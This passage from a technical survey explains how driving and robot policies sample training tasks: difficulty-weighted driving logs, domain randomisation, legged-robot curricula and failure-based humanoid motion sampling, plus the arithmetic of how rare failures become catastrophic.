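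With the reward added, the combined method failed more often than imitation alone on the full test set when both trained on the whole log or on its hardest tenth. Part of the difference comes from the simulation, where other vehicles replay their recorded paths and can hit the controlled car if it is no longer where the log had it. Such crashes made up 15 of the combined method's 40 classified failures, compared with six of 40 for imitation. The combined method also drove less far as its training data became harder, covering 95 per cent of the recorded distance after training on the whole log, 88 per cent with the hardest tenth and 75 per cent with the hardest hundredth.

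Discarding too much data can worsen performance even on hard tests. A simpler form of imitation, which copies the recorded action at each moment, had a failure rate of 9.74 per cent on the hardest 1 per cent of tests when it trained on all the data. The rate fell to 5.79 per cent when it trained on only the hardest tenth (400,000 examples), but was 7.66 per cent with only the hardest hundredth (40,000 examples).

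### Predicting where the current policy will fail

The difficulty score in both 2022 experiments stayed fixed while the planner improved, so a segment could keep its high score and large share of training long after the planner had learned it. *From Attacks to Curricula* (Mei, Nie and colleagues, June 2026) instead predicts which scenarios the current policy will fail. It also creates new dangerous scenarios by changing the path of a nearby vehicle so that it endangers the car.

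Some of these artificial conflicts are impossible to solve. A sampler that favours failures would keep selecting them, so Mei and colleagues first tuned the generator to avoid them. They tested each scenario with a rule-based driver that knew every other vehicle's future position. They counted a scenario as solvable if this driver completed at least 85 per cent of the route without a collision. After tuning, the share of unsolvable scenarios fell from about 4 per cent to 0.1 per cent. Some "solvable" scenarios may still be impossible for a car that has to predict what other vehicles will do.

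Every 25,000 training steps, a separate network estimates the probability p that the current policy will succeed in each scenario. It uses the policy's actions in 149 fixed traffic situations, as well as the actions the policy would take, and their estimated values, in situations recorded during an earlier attempt. The sampler then weights each scenario by 1 − p, so one with a predicted success rate of 30 per cent is sampled seven times as often as one with 90 per cent. In the tenth of cases with the highest predicted probability of failure, the policy failed 88.5 per cent of the time.

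Mei and colleagues trained with 382 recorded scenarios and tested on 98 others. The table compares four samplers that all used the tuned generator. The static sampler used predefined measures of complexity and risk, and the history-based one used the policy's past results.

| Sampler | Crash rate, normal traffic | Crash rate, adversarial traffic | Training steps to a normal crash rate below 16% |
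|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 14.79% | 33.27% | 692,842 |
| Static | 14.70% | 35.50% | 876,497 |
| History-based | 14.85% | 34.97% | 913,249 |
| Predicted success | 11.80% | 31.37% | 564,274 |

Static and history-based sampling did no better than random sampling in normal traffic and slightly worse in adversarial traffic. Sampling by predicted success did better in both, but the evidence is weak. With 98 scenarios, its three-point lead in normal traffic amounts to about three crashes, and its lead in adversarial traffic is smaller than the variation between runs. The paper's headline 40.6 per cent reduction in training steps comes from comparing the full method with a baseline that used a different generator and sampler. Compared with random sampling using the same generator, the reduction is about 19 per cent.

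The poor result for static sampling doesn't refute Bronstein and colleagues, because their score came from simulated outcomes rather than predefined measures, and their log had millions of mostly uneventful segments. Ranking scenarios by difficulty helps less when a generator already supplies plenty of dangerous ones.

### Searching for a training distribution

All these samplers assume that difficulty, or the chance of failure, indicates what is worth practising. Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lamarck's Driving School*, drop that assumption and judge a scenario distribution by how well a policy drives after training on it. Their October 2026 study describes each distribution by features such as traffic density, initial speed and the time gap between vehicles, and searches for good ones as follows:

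1. Ten candidate distributions each get a copy of a driving policy.
2. Each policy trains for 25,000 steps on scenarios sampled to match its distribution.
3. The policies drive 100 separate evaluation scenarios and receive a score that combines safety, efficiency and compliance with traffic rules.
4. The best candidates pass on their trained policies, while the search recombines and randomly alters their distributions to make the next ten.

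After 12 generations, Ye and colleagues averaged the successful distributions into a fixed six-stage schedule, which a new policy can follow without repeating the search. The first stage has dense traffic and short gaps, the second has smoother driving, and the third has fast, crowded traffic. The fourth has sparse traffic on roads with complicated edges, and the last two have generous gaps and calmer driving. The most demanding interactions come in the middle, unlike in a curriculum that steadily gets harder.

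Over five runs, policies trained on this schedule scored an average of 82.71 out of 100, compared with 78.62 for replaying the recorded scenarios, 79.77 for an easy-to-hard curriculum and 80.09 for adversarial training. On 100 test scenarios from Waymo's data, the schedule cut the collision rate from 18.2 per cent with replay to 13.2 per cent. On 83 scenarios from a second data set, nuScenes, its clearest gain was in staying on the road. Its collision rate there was 21.9 per cent, almost the same as replay's 22.2 per cent and above adversarial training's 20.0 per cent.

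The comparison doesn't isolate the sampling rule, because the schedule could draw on more than 2,000 generated variants of the 400 recorded scenarios, while replay used only the originals. Finding the schedule took three million training steps, ten times as many as training one policy with it, so the search is worthwhile only if developers reuse the result. Ye and colleagues derived the six stages afterwards by averaging and grouping the winners, and they don't claim this is the only possible division.

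### How companies find and build rare scenarios

Carmakers' suppliers and robotaxi companies also describe deliberately looking for failures, though they are describing their own products, not reporting controlled comparisons. In *Why Learning from Data Gets Harder in the Tail* (2026), Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, two leaders of the driving-technology company Mobileye, write that end-to-end learning systems often need orders of magnitude more data for marginal improvements. In a companion post, *Driving The Long Tail*, they write that scaling up data and models is useful but too slow to reach very low error rates on rare, safety-critical scenarios. They propose treating finding failures and correcting them as separate jobs.

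Mobileye uses two tools for this, which it presented in May 2026 in *Diagnosing the Long Tail*. CBINEWS's Chinese-language version, *解析长尾挑战* (2026), describes the steps. The first tool, Meteor, searches millions of hours of driving for recurring failures. If the driving system misses an object on the road, for example, Meteor might generate the hypothesis that the system tends to overlook low, small obstacles that blend into the surface. It then searches the recordings for similar scenes and tests whether the system fails on those too. If it does, Meteor selects suitable examples for further training. Meteor skips one-off events that are almost impossible to reproduce, because Mobileye considers them to have little training value.

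Even a large archive may hold only a few examples of a confirmed weakness. The second tool, Genario, rebuilds the failure as a photorealistic synthetic scene and varies the obstacle's shape and position, the road layout, the light and the weather. Meteor raises the sampling rate of rare tasks, while Genario can also create tasks that the log doesn't contain. But Genario starts from known failures, so it is better at producing variations of a known weakness than at revealing a new one.

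Waymo describes a similar process in *10 AI Lessons from Driving 200+ Million Fully Autonomous Miles* (2026). An AI "critic" looks for undesirable driving in the millions of miles its cars drive each week and in tens of billions of simulated miles, so engineers can study the most complex cases. The company also simulates events such as a vehicle cutting across three freeway lanes. It considers replayed traffic insufficient for this because the other vehicles don't respond to the simulated car. The main experiments by Bronstein and Lu and their colleagues had the same limitation.

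Waymo supplements training with a separate onboard system that checks the paths the driving software proposes against physical limits and traffic laws, and can reject any of them. If this system detects the danger, it can prevent a weakness left by the training data from causing a failure on the road.

### A good average and unexpected failures

Waymo's cars keep meeting unexpected situations as the company expands to 15 US cities and beyond, according to The Star's *Waymo is growing faster than ever. So are its glitches* (2026). In a post from the same month, Waymo writes that, after more than 200 million driverless miles, its safety data show its cars are already making roads safer in the cities it serves.

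Both can be true, because an average over so many miles can be very good while the cars handle one kind of situation badly. If a driverless car entered a road closed for construction without hitting anyone, for example, that mistake would not add to a count of injury crashes.

The mistake also would not show that the sampling rule was at fault. Closures might have been too rare in the training data, or absent from it. But the car could also have misread the barriers, relied on an outdated map or applied the wrong rule to a situation it had recognised correctly, and the onboard check could have failed to stop it. More training on closures might help in only some of these cases.

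## Robots trained in simulation and used in the real world

When a developer trains a robot in simulation with uniform sampling, the ranges they choose for the simulator parameters determine which conditions the policy trains on and how much it trains on each. The developer has no log of recorded conditions that would set how often each one occurs.

Active Domain Randomization (Mehta and colleagues, 2019) keeps the ranges of simulator parameters fixed and changes how often training samples each part of them. Automatic domain randomisation, which OpenAI developed for a robot hand in 2019, changes the ranges but still samples uniformly within them. Both names shorten to ADR, so "ADR" can refer to either method.

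### Weak engines on the lunar lander

Mehta and colleagues first varied a single parameter, the main engine strength of the simulated lunar lander. They compared three policies: one trained only at the default strength of 13, one trained on strengths sampled uniformly from 8 to 20, and one trained on strengths sampled uniformly from 8 to 11. All three solved the task at strengths above 12. The first two failed at low strengths, but the third did well across the whole range, including the stronger engines it had not been trained on.

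Two thirds of the full range of engine strengths lies above 12, so about two thirds of the uniformly sampled episodes used engines that even the policy trained with a fixed engine learned to handle. The narrow range worked because skill carried over from weak engines to strong ones, though not from strong to weak.

The policy trained on the narrow range did at least as well as the uniform policy almost everywhere, so the uniform policy's failures were not a trade-off for a higher average. Better policies for the whole range existed, but a million steps of uniform training did not produce one. The lander's failures therefore reflect too little useful practice rather than a conflict between tasks.

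### Finding hard settings with a discriminator

The range from 8 to 11 was hand-picked after tests had shown that weak engines were harder. With many parameters, a developer seldom knows where the hard region is. Active Domain Randomization searches for it during training:

1. A group of small sampling policies, ten for the lander, propose simulator settings. Each one moves its previous proposal a short distance through the parameter box.
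2. The robot's policy runs once in each proposed simulator and once in a reference simulator with default settings.
3. A discriminator, which is a small neural network, estimates from each run whether it came from a randomised simulator or the reference one. The more confidently it recognises a randomised run, the larger the reward for the sampling policy that proposed the setting.
4. The robot's policy trains on the randomised runs only. The sampling policies update towards settings with higher rewards, while a second term in the update pushes them apart so that they don't all propose the same setting. The discriminator then trains on both kinds of run.

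If the lander crashes with a weak engine, its run differs from the reference run, so that engine setting gets a high reward and appears more often. Once the policy learns to land with that setting, the two runs become harder to tell apart and the reward falls. This produced the shift described earlier, in which sampling was roughly uniform for about 650,000 steps, then moved from strong engines to weak ones, reaching the weak ones at about 800,000 steps. The final policy performed nearly as well as the one trained on the hand-picked range.

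The discriminator detects differences in behaviour, which are only a proxy for failure. A robot that carries a heavy load slowly but safely also behaves differently from the reference, so the sampler could keep choosing a setting the policy has already mastered. The method also needs a reference run for every randomised run, which would roughly double the amount of simulation if the runs were equally long. The million-step training budget includes only the steps in randomised simulators, so comparisons at equal budgets leave out the reference runs.

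Reusing the trained sampler can recover part of the effort of training it. Mehta and colleagues used a saved sampler and discriminator to train a new lander policy from scratch. The new policy generalised better than the first, although it learned the default setting more slowly.

### Slippery pucks and an arm that cannot lift itself

The next experiment randomised the puck's friction and damping in the pushing task. In the reference simulator, the puck stops as soon as the arm stops pushing. In about a quarter of the training range, it keeps sliding, which makes it harder to control. The learned sampler concentrated on the settings with the lowest friction and damping.

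Mehta and colleagues then tested the policies on pucks more slippery than any in training. The k-fold guarantee described earlier does not cover such pucks, so any improvement had to come from the pucks' similarity to the slippery corner. Active Domain Randomization beat uniform sampling in all but one test region, and its results varied less. On the hardest test setting, the uniformly trained policy improved early in training and then lost much of that skill, while the policy trained with Active Domain Randomization had smaller setbacks and recovered from them.

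The reaching task randomised two parameters for each joint of a four-jointed arm, eight in all. The joint's maximum torque ranged from one to four times its default, and a control gain, listed in the paper as damping, ranged from 0.3 to 2.0 times its default. In the hard test, every torque was at the bottom of its range and every gain was at 0.2 times its default, just below its range. Under those settings the arm can sag into a position from which it is too weak to lift itself, and the run then fails whatever the policy does.

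Uniform training gave highly variable results on this test, so one policy might avoid the trap while another trained the same way fell into it. Active Domain Randomization gave better and more consistent results. All these simulated comparisons used five training seeds with five runs each.

### The same policies on real arms

Mehta and colleagues also transferred both kinds of policy, without further training, to a Poppy Ergo Jr., a small 3D-printed robot arm. For reaching, they changed the torque of the real motors, and for pushing, they changed the friction of the real puck. In each setting, they ran five policies per method on 25 random goals each, for a total of 125 trials per method.

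Active Domain Randomization did better than uniform sampling in some settings and about as well in others, and its results varied less. This is stronger evidence for more consistent performance than for better average performance. The paper presents the results only as plots, and the 125 trials come from just five training runs per method, so they measure the performance of those ten policies much more precisely than the effect of the sampler. Still, the experiment is one of the few direct tests of uniform against non-uniform parameter sampling on physical robots.

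### Widening the ranges: OpenAI's robot hand

Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019), in *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, started from a practical problem. OpenAI had already trained a five-fingered hand in simulation to turn a block to requested orientations, but engineers had needed months to tune the randomisation ranges by hand. Automatic domain randomisation replaces the tuning with a rule:

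1. Training begins in a single simulator, calibrated to the real hand, so every range has zero width.
2. In some episodes the algorithm picks one parameter at random and fixes it at its current lower or upper limit. It draws all the other parameters uniformly from their current ranges.
3. It records the policy's performance in these episodes separately for each limit. When it has enough results for a limit, it averages them.
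4. If the average is above a high threshold, the limit moves outwards by a fixed step. If the average is below a low threshold, the limit moves inwards.
5. In the remaining episodes, the algorithm draws every parameter uniformly from the current box.

The policy also trains on the episodes from step 2, so it gets somewhat more training at the edges than it would under uniform sampling. Sampling inside the box is otherwise uniform. The tests set only one parameter to its limit at a time and average the results, so a range can keep widening even if the policy fails whenever several parameters are extreme together.

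Akkaya and colleagues tested seven policies on the real hand with the block task, in ten trials each. The score for a trial was the number of successful turns in a row, up to 50, and the trial ended when the hand dropped the block or ran out of time. The table leaves out the older policy from the hand's first version. The simulated score comes from the manually chosen ranges. The "width" column gives the average logarithm of the range widths, so an increase of 0.69 means the typical range doubled.

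| Training ranges | Width | Mean successes, simulation | Mean successes, real hand | Median, real hand |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Manual, 13.8 days | −0.35 | 42.5 | 2.7 | 1.0 |
| Automatic, 0.6 days | −0.88 | 21.0 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| Automatic, 4.4 days | −0.14 | 34.4 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Automatic, 13.8 days | 0.13 | 40.5 | 13.3 | 11.5 |
| Automatic, longer run | 0.31 | 45.0 | 16.0 | 12.5 |
| Automatic, longest run | 0.39 | 46.7 | 32.0 | 42.0 |

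The two policies trained for 13.8 days can be compared fairly because they used the same network and amount of computing. The automatic ranges were at least 1.6 times as wide on average, and the policy trained on them achieved about five times as many successes on the real hand. The gap of 10.6 successes is nearly three times its standard error, although each figure comes from a single training run. The two longer runs also used more computing power, so their higher scores don't isolate the effect of the ranges.

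In simulation, the policy with manual ranges scored slightly higher, 42.5 against 40.5. But it was tested on the same distribution it had trained on, so the test could not show how poorly that distribution suited the real hand. Engineers had tuned the ranges for an earlier version of the hand and did not retune them when the hardware changed. The older policy averaged 18.8 successes on the original hardware and only 4.0 on the new hardware. The comparison therefore shows the harm done by ranges that are too narrow or in the wrong place, but provides little evidence about sampling uniformly within well-chosen ranges.

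In a second experiment, run only in simulation, Akkaya and colleagues tested whether the gradual widening mattered or only the final ranges. They took the ranges reached at four stages of automatic training and trained a new policy from scratch on each, with uniform draws throughout. All four learned more slowly than a policy whose ranges grew as it improved, and the wider the fixed ranges, the slower the learning. A wide uniform distribution can therefore suit the end of training even when it slows learning at the start.

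The hand's policy has a memory, and Akkaya and colleagues argue that training it on increasingly varied simulators amounts to meta-learning. Once there are too many simulators for the policy to memorise a solution for each, it does better by inferring the current physics and adjusting to it. In this account, a wider range of simulator settings helps even if the added settings never occur on the real hand, because it forces the policy to adapt.

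Automatic ranges made less difference for the network that locates the block in camera images. Its average error on real images was 5.09 degrees and 7.85 millimetres with automatic ranges, and 5.19 degrees and 8.53 millimetres with manual ranges. Using randomisation at all mattered far more than how the ranges were set. A version of the network for the Rubik's cube had an orientation error on real images of about 8 degrees when trained with randomisation and 129 degrees when trained without it, although the version trained without it was more accurate in simulation.

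OpenAI used the same method to train the hand to manipulate a Rubik's cube. The company's announcement, *Solving Rubik's Cube with a robot hand* (2019), reports that the system could cope with disturbances it had never encountered in training, such as a prod from a stuffed giraffe. This demonstration did not include a uniformly trained policy for comparison.

### Learning the distribution itself

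Both methods adjust the distribution using results from simulation alone. In *How to pick the domain randomization parameters for sim-to-real transfer*, Vuong, Vikram and colleagues (2019) use performance on the target system instead. An inner loop trains a policy on a given distribution of simulators, and an outer loop tests that policy on the target system and uses the score to choose a better distribution.

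They tested it by moving policies from one simulator, Dart, to another, MuJoCo, which stood in for the real world. They randomised masses, damping and gravity, with nine parameters for a one-legged hopper and 15 for a two-legged walker. Policies trained on the optimised distribution scored 102 per cent higher on the hopper and 80 per cent higher on the walker than policies trained on the starting distribution. Over five seeds, the smallest gains were 28 per cent on the hopper and 19 per cent on the walker.

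These effects are large, but the starting point was weak. Each parameter began with a bell curve centred on Dart's own value, with a variance of 1 whatever the parameter's units. That is a spread of roughly 10 per cent for gravity, which is about 9.8, but it would be 100 per cent for a damping coefficient of 1. The optimiser could also move the centre of each curve towards values that suited MuJoCo. The result therefore shows that the location and width of the distribution matter a great deal for transfer. Vuong and colleagues did not compare uniform sampling with anything, and they did not use a physical robot. On hardware, every step of the outer loop would need trials with a newly trained policy, and some of these policies would have been trained on unsuitable distributions.

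DORAEMON, the method in *Domain Randomization via Entropy Maximization* (2023), needs no trials on the target. It makes the distribution of simulator parameters as spread out as possible, as measured by entropy, while keeping the current policy's success rate above a set level. When each parameter has a fixed range, the uniform distribution has the highest entropy, so the method would end at uniform sampling if the policy could succeed often enough everywhere. Like OpenAI's method, it moves toward uniform coverage only as far as the policy's performance allows.

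Most of these methods model each parameter separately, so they can't express a rule such as "heavy loads only with strong motors". Vuong and colleagues suggest more flexible generative models, such as normalising flows, which can represent dependencies between parameters. The adversary described earlier uses such a flow to generate tasks. For legged robots, these dependencies matter even with only two parameters.

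### Commands for fast-running robots

A legged robot's policy usually has to follow a command, such as a forward speed and a turning rate. Each combination of speed and turning rate is a task, and uniform sampling makes every combination within fixed limits on each equally likely. Margolis, Yang and colleagues (2022) studied this setting with the Mini Cheetah, a four-legged robot, in *Rapid Locomotion via Reinforcement Learning*.

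In simulation, uniform sampling worked when forward speed ranged from −1 to 1 metres per second and turning rate from −1 to 1 radians per second. With ranges of −4 to 4 and −5 to 5, training failed completely. The robot jittered on the spot, so its error was as large as the command. The narrower ranges cover only 5 per cent of the combinations of speed and turning rate in the wider ones. Early in training, the robot therefore got few commands it could follow even roughly. The rest gave it almost no reward to learn from, because random leg movements almost never produce fast running.

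Uniform sampling gave the difficult commands 95 per cent of the training, and the policy learned neither those nor the easy ones. It lacked early practice on easy tasks that lead to the hard ones. The usual complaint about uniform sampling is the opposite, that it gives difficult tasks too little training.

Margolis and colleagues tried two remedies. Both start with the small rectangle and add neighbouring commands whenever the robot follows a command well enough. The "box" version widens the ranges of speed and turning rate separately. The "grid" version divides the rectangle into cells of 0.5 by 0.5 and adds them one by one. Both versions learned to run, and over five seeds the grid version followed a larger range of commands at every level of permitted error.

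The grid does better because speed and turning rate interact. The sideways acceleration in a turn is their product, so running at 4 metres per second while turning at 5 radians per second requires 20 metres per second squared, about twice the acceleration due to gravity. On flat ground, that takes a coefficient of friction of about 2, more than most surfaces provide. The box version unlocks such combinations as soon as the robot can manage the speed and the turning rate separately, and then wastes practice on them, whereas the grid version can leave them out. The grid version still samples uniformly from the cells it has unlocked.

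On the real robot, policies trained with the grid averaged 3.8 metres per second over three seeds, and the fastest reached 3.9, compared with the robot's previous record of 3.7. Margolis and colleagues did not run the uniformly trained policy on hardware. That policy jitters on the spot, so a hardware test would have shown little. The comparison of samplers therefore comes from simulation, and the hardware result shows only that the better sampler's policy transfers to the real robot.

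The policy transferred well partly because it could infer friction, mass and motor strength from the robot's recent movements. Without this ability, a policy trained on the same randomised physics reached only 2.5 metres per second on the real robot, although it had been nearly as fast in simulation (5.1 against 5.5). When Margolis and colleagues made training more varied by adding rough ground to the simulator, the robot could follow fewer commands on flat ground. The policy trained only on flat ground still averaged 3.4 metres per second over ten metres of uneven grass.

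Later work follows this pattern. *Learning Agility and Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Curricular Hindsight Reinforcement Learning* (2023) reports that a policy trained without a curriculum had sharply higher errors above 3 metres per second. Other curricula handled high speeds but were less accurate than the paper's method between 1 and 2 metres per second. *S-Cheetah* (2026) trains a controller for a robot with a flexible spine, starting with 10 per cent of the full command range. Training widens the speed range when the tracking reward exceeds 80 per cent and the turning range when it exceeds 60 per cent. The two ranges grow independently, as in the box version.

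The same approach helps with terrain, at least in simulation. Liu and Chen's PATH method moves from easy environments to harder ones. They tested it with a two-legged walker on 1,000 terrains drawn uniformly from an eight-parameter space of gaps, stumps, stairs and rough ground. After equal numbers of training updates, uniform randomisation solved 1 per cent of the terrains and PATH solved 11 per cent. In a maze task where most layouts were easy, uniform randomisation solved 95.0 per cent and PATH solved 99.4 per cent. The relative gain was much larger on the terrains, most of which were too hard for either method.

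### A staged curriculum on a wheeled robot

A test with a real wheeled robot suggests that starting in an easy environment can have benefits that don't appear in simulation. In *Sim-to-Real Transfer with Incremental Environment Complexity for Reinforcement Learning*, Chaffre, Moras and colleagues (2020) trained the robot to reach a target using a depth camera. Training moved from an empty room to one with fixed obstacles, and then to one where some obstacles changed position. The robot moved up a stage when its recent success rate was high enough and moved back a stage when that rate fell below 50 per cent. In simulation, this staged training did no better than training only in one of the two rooms with obstacles.

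With the best of three ways of presenting the camera data, the staged policy succeeded in 47 per cent of 500 runs on the real robot, against 33 and 24 per cent for the two single-room policies, which also had 500 runs each. With the other two, it beat the better single-room policy by only 3 and 4 percentage points, which is about the size of the random error. Chaffre and colleagues did not train a policy on a uniform mixture of the three rooms, so the advantage may come from the variety of rooms rather than their order.

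### Motion segments for humanoid robots

Many developers of humanoid robots now train them to copy recorded human movements. A policy learns to follow a *reference motion*, a recording adapted to the robot's body, and each training episode starts at some point in the recording. The possible starting points are the tasks, and uniform sampling makes them all equally likely. If a three-minute recording includes a two-second cartwheel, about 1 per cent of episodes start during the cartwheel.

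Liao, Truong and colleagues (2025), in *BeyondMimic*, replaced this rule with one based on failures. They divide the recording into one-second segments and keep a smoothed failure rate r for each. An episode fails if the robot falls or strays too far from the reference. Because a failure often results from a mistake a moment earlier, such as a poor take-off, the sampler also credits failures to the seconds before them. The probability of starting in segment s is proportional to

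r_s + αr_{s+1} + α²r_{s+2} + …,

where α is less than 1 and the sum runs over a fixed number of segments. The sampler then mixes in some uniform draws so that the policy doesn't forget the easy parts.

Suppose that 175 of the 180 segments in a recording have a failure rate of 2 per cent and the other five have a rate of 70 per cent. Suppose also that a tenth of the draws are uniform and the rest are proportional to failure rate, ignoring the credit for earlier seconds. The five hard segments then get about 45 per cent of the starts, compared with less than 3 per cent under uniform sampling.

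Liao and colleagues measured how many training iterations a policy needed before it could complete an entire motion in a second simulator. "Failed" means it still could not after 30,000 iterations.

| Motion | Uniform starts | Failure-based starts |
|---|---|---|
| Footballer's goal celebration (short) | 3,000 | 1,500 |
| Balancing exercise (short) | 2,800 | 1,800 |
| First dance (about 3 minutes) | Failed at a cartwheel | 8,000 |
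| Second dance (about 3 minutes) | Failed at a jumping spin | 9,000 |
| Fighting and sports (about 3 minutes) | Failed at a balance | 10,000 |

Failure-based sampling sped up learning on short motions and was necessary for the policy to learn the long ones. This is some of the clearest evidence against uniform sampling in robotics, because only the sampler changed and the failures occurred at identifiable hard moments. However, the evidence covers only five motions, with one figure for each and no measure of variation between runs.

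Liao and colleagues then showed a real Unitree G1 humanoid robot performing cartwheels, sprints and spinning jumps. Those trials did not include a policy trained with uniform sampling for comparison, so the evidence that the sampler helps comes from simulation, as it does for the Mini Cheetah.

Failure-based sampling has since become common in this field, and developers have added safeguards against oversampling failures. *General Humanoid Whole-Body Control via Pretraining and Fast Adaptation* (2026) uses failure-based sampling to choose a motion and then a segment of that motion. *OmniTrack* (2026) sets upper and lower limits on each segment's probability. *X-WBC* (2026) caps failure rates at 50 times the mean, draws a tenth of its samples uniformly, and removes any segment that the policy fails 98 per cent of the time. Such segments often contain motions that no robot could perform, because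 the original human movement was converted incorrectly.

Without such a safeguard, the sampler can keep choosing starts that are too hard to learn from. *KungfuAthleteBot* (2026) describes a martial-arts motion on which error-driven sampling kept restarting the robot in mid-air poses it could not yet achieve, so episodes stayed short and the robot learned little. With the paper's own sampling rule, LKE, the robot reached usable tracking much earlier. The comparison covers only two non-uniform samplers on one motion, so it doesn't show how uniform starts would have performed.

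Failure counts also miss mistakes that don't end an episode. *RedirectMimic* (2026) trains a humanoid to replace part of a recorded movement with something else. A robot that ignores the edit and copies the original movement perfectly stays upright, so no failure is counted. The method therefore supplements failure-based sampling with episodes that start at points drawn uniformly from the edited intervals and the moments leading up to them. It caps these extra episodes so that the robot still practises everything else.

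Rare tasks can also need a separate correction. In *Holosoma-Tracker*, Cao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) trained a G1 controller at Amazon on about 175,000 clips. Within the clips in use at any time, the sampler picks one-second segments in proportion to their failure rates. But each processor holds only 1,024 clips at once, and the sampler can't measure a clip's failures until the clip enters this pool. Clips with low postures, most of which come from the rarest group in the collection, are therefore given ten times their normal weight when clips are chosen for the pool.

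The resulting controller had smaller errors in simulated walking than nine publicly released ones, and operators used it to move objects by remotely controlling a real G1. It was weaker than some of the other controllers at very dynamic movements and at movements on the ground, which Cao and colleagues did not design it for. The other controllers also used different data, networks and rewards, so these results do not isolate the effect of the sampling rule.

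*What Matters in Humanoid General Motion Tracking?* (Amadio and Mingo Hoffman, July 2026) changed six design choices in humanoid training one at a time, including the robot's memory of recent movements and the stiffness of its joints. It also tested selected policies on a real G1 robot. Every version used the same sampler, which replays badly tracked clips more often and keeps a uniform share for the rest, so the study did not measure the effect of the sampling method either.

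## How weak performance on rare tasks becomes catastrophic failure

Most failures on rare tasks do little damage. When a simulated robot falls over, for example, the next episode begins. A *catastrophic failure* does severe damage that nobody can undo, such as a death or a wrecked machine. Weak performance on a rare task leads to one only if failing the task can cause such damage, the task comes up in real use, and neither testing nor a backup system catches the problem first.

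### Few failures, most of the harm

The expected harm from a task, per use of the system, is

frequency of the task × probability of failing it × cost of a failure.

The table applies this to an invented delivery robot over 10,000 trips. One unit of cost is the cost of a late parcel.

| Task | Trips | Chance of failure | Cost of one failure | Expected failures | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
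| Ordinary delivery | 9,899 | 0.1% | 1 | 9.9 | 9.9 |
| Crowded pavement | 100 | 2% | 5 | 2.0 | 10 |
| Child runs into the robot's path | 1 | 20% | 1,000 | 0.2 | 200 |

The robot completes 99.88 per cent of its trips. The task it meets once in 10,000 trips causes less than 2 per cent of its failures but 91 per cent of the harm.

Halving the failure rate on ordinary deliveries would prevent about five failures and 5 units of harm. Halving it on the rarest task would prevent a tenth of a failure and 100 units of harm, but raise the success rate by only 0.001 percentage points. A developer who compares robots with these two improvements by success rate would therefore choose the more harmful one. Average-risk training leads to the same choice if its loss counts every failure equally.

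A backup system can reduce the harm from a policy's failures without improving the policy. If a separate emergency stop catches nine in ten of the robot's failures to avoid a child, the expected harm from that task falls from 200 units to 20, which is about half of the new total.

### Rare per ride, frequent per year

Suppose a robotaxi has a one-in-a-million chance of a certain serious failure on each ride, and the service gives 500,000 rides a week. The chance of at least one such failure in any week is

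1 − (1 − 10⁻⁶)^500,000 ≈ 39 per cent,

and the expected number is 26 a year. A single car giving 20 rides a day would go about 137 years between such failures on average, so nobody could learn of the problem by watching one car.

The policy doesn't have to be very bad at the task for this to happen. A task that comes up once in 10,000 rides, and that the policy handles correctly 99 times out of 100, produces this failure rate. If the service then moves to a city where the task comes up once in 100 rides, the same policy will fail 2,600 times a year with the same number of rides.

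Growth has a similar effect. When the number of rides doubles, the failure rate per ride has to halve to keep the yearly number of failures constant. A service can therefore become safer per ride while having more accidents each year.

### The same weakness in every machine

Human drivers have different weaknesses, so a confusing road layout leads only some of them to make mistakes. The cars in a robotaxi fleet usually run the same software, so a layout that causes one car to fail is likely to cause the others to fail too.

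This can leave the average failure rate unchanged while making the worst days much worse. Suppose 1,000 cars all meet the same unusual condition on a given day. If each car has an independent 1 per cent chance of failing, about ten fail. If the cars share a policy that always fails under one condition in 100 and handles the rest, no car fails on 99 days out of 100 and all 1,000 fail on the other day. The average is ten a day in both cases. Real fleets fall in between, because even identical cars approach a situation at different speeds and in different traffic.

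Because robotaxis in a fleet share software, failures in a few cars can lead to the recall of thousands. In June 2026, Waymo recalled more than 3,800 robotaxis after at least 13 instances of cars driving into highway construction zones (ABC7 San Francisco, *Waymo pulls nearly 3,900 robotaxis after cars drive into closed highway work zones*, 2026). The company updated the software and paused its freeway service (Miller, *Waymo recalls nearly 4,000 robotaxis after cars enter freeway work zones*, 2026). In November it recalled all 4,488 of its driverless vehicles because some had entered closed freeway lanes and some had failed to stay stopped for police hand signals (Rivers, *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*, 2026). None of these reports traces the errors to the sampling of training data.

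Shared software also has an advantage because a successful fix improves every car that receives it, whereas a human driver who learns from a near miss improves only their own driving.

### When the first attempt does the damage

A meta-learning model needs data from a new task to adapt to it, and a robot usually has to try the task to get that data. Wang and colleagues call this *few-shot* adaptation, unlike *zero-shot* adaptation, where the model must perform without data from the task.

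MAML's objective measures the loss after adaptation, so it doesn't directly penalise damage during the trial runs. Suppose a robot needs five trials to adapt to a new surface, and each trial has a 10 per cent chance of wrecking it. Its chance of surviving all five is 0.9⁵, or about 59 per cent. The robot could still get a near-perfect score on a benchmark that resets it after each fall and scores only the adapted policy. A real robot would have to stop adapting if it reached a state it couldn't recover from, like the arm that sagged too low to lift itself.

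Adaptation is much more useful when the system can collect the data it needs safely. A legged robot with memory can estimate friction while walking slowly and use that estimate when it starts to run. A driver can feel the road getting slippery before reaching a sharp bend. When there is no warning, as on a single patch of black ice, the policy has to cope with the new condition at the first attempt, so its zero-shot performance is the relevant measure.

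### Tests that miss what training missed

Before releasing a policy, developers often test it on tasks drawn from the same distribution as the training tasks, so a task that was rare in training is just as rare in testing. If the delivery robot's developers test it on 10,000 random trips, there is an 82 per cent chance of seeing no failure involving a child. If no training task involved a child, and the tests come from the same simulator, no number of tests will reveal the problem.

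A system can pass every test and still have a substantial failure rate. If the true failure rate is p, the chance that n independent tests produce no failures is (1 − p)ⁿ. This falls to 5 per cent when n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p), which is about 3/p for small p. So if n independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/n with 95 per cent confidence (the *rule of three*).

After 10,000 test rides without a failure, the upper limit on the failure rate is three in 10,000, which would allow 150 failures a week at 500,000 rides a week. Showing that the rate is below one in a million takes three million rides without a failure, or six weeks of the service's entire traffic. The rule also applies only if the tests resemble real use and the software stays the same throughout. Running one scenario 1,000 times doesn't count as 1,000 tests of driving in general.

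Kalra and Paddock (2016) applied this reasoning to self-driving cars in *Driving to Safety*, a report for the research institute RAND. Their benchmark was the 2013 US rate of 1.09 deaths, 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. The table shows how many miles a fleet would have to drive to support three conclusions with 95 per cent confidence.

| What the miles would show | Deaths | Reported injuries | Reported crashes |
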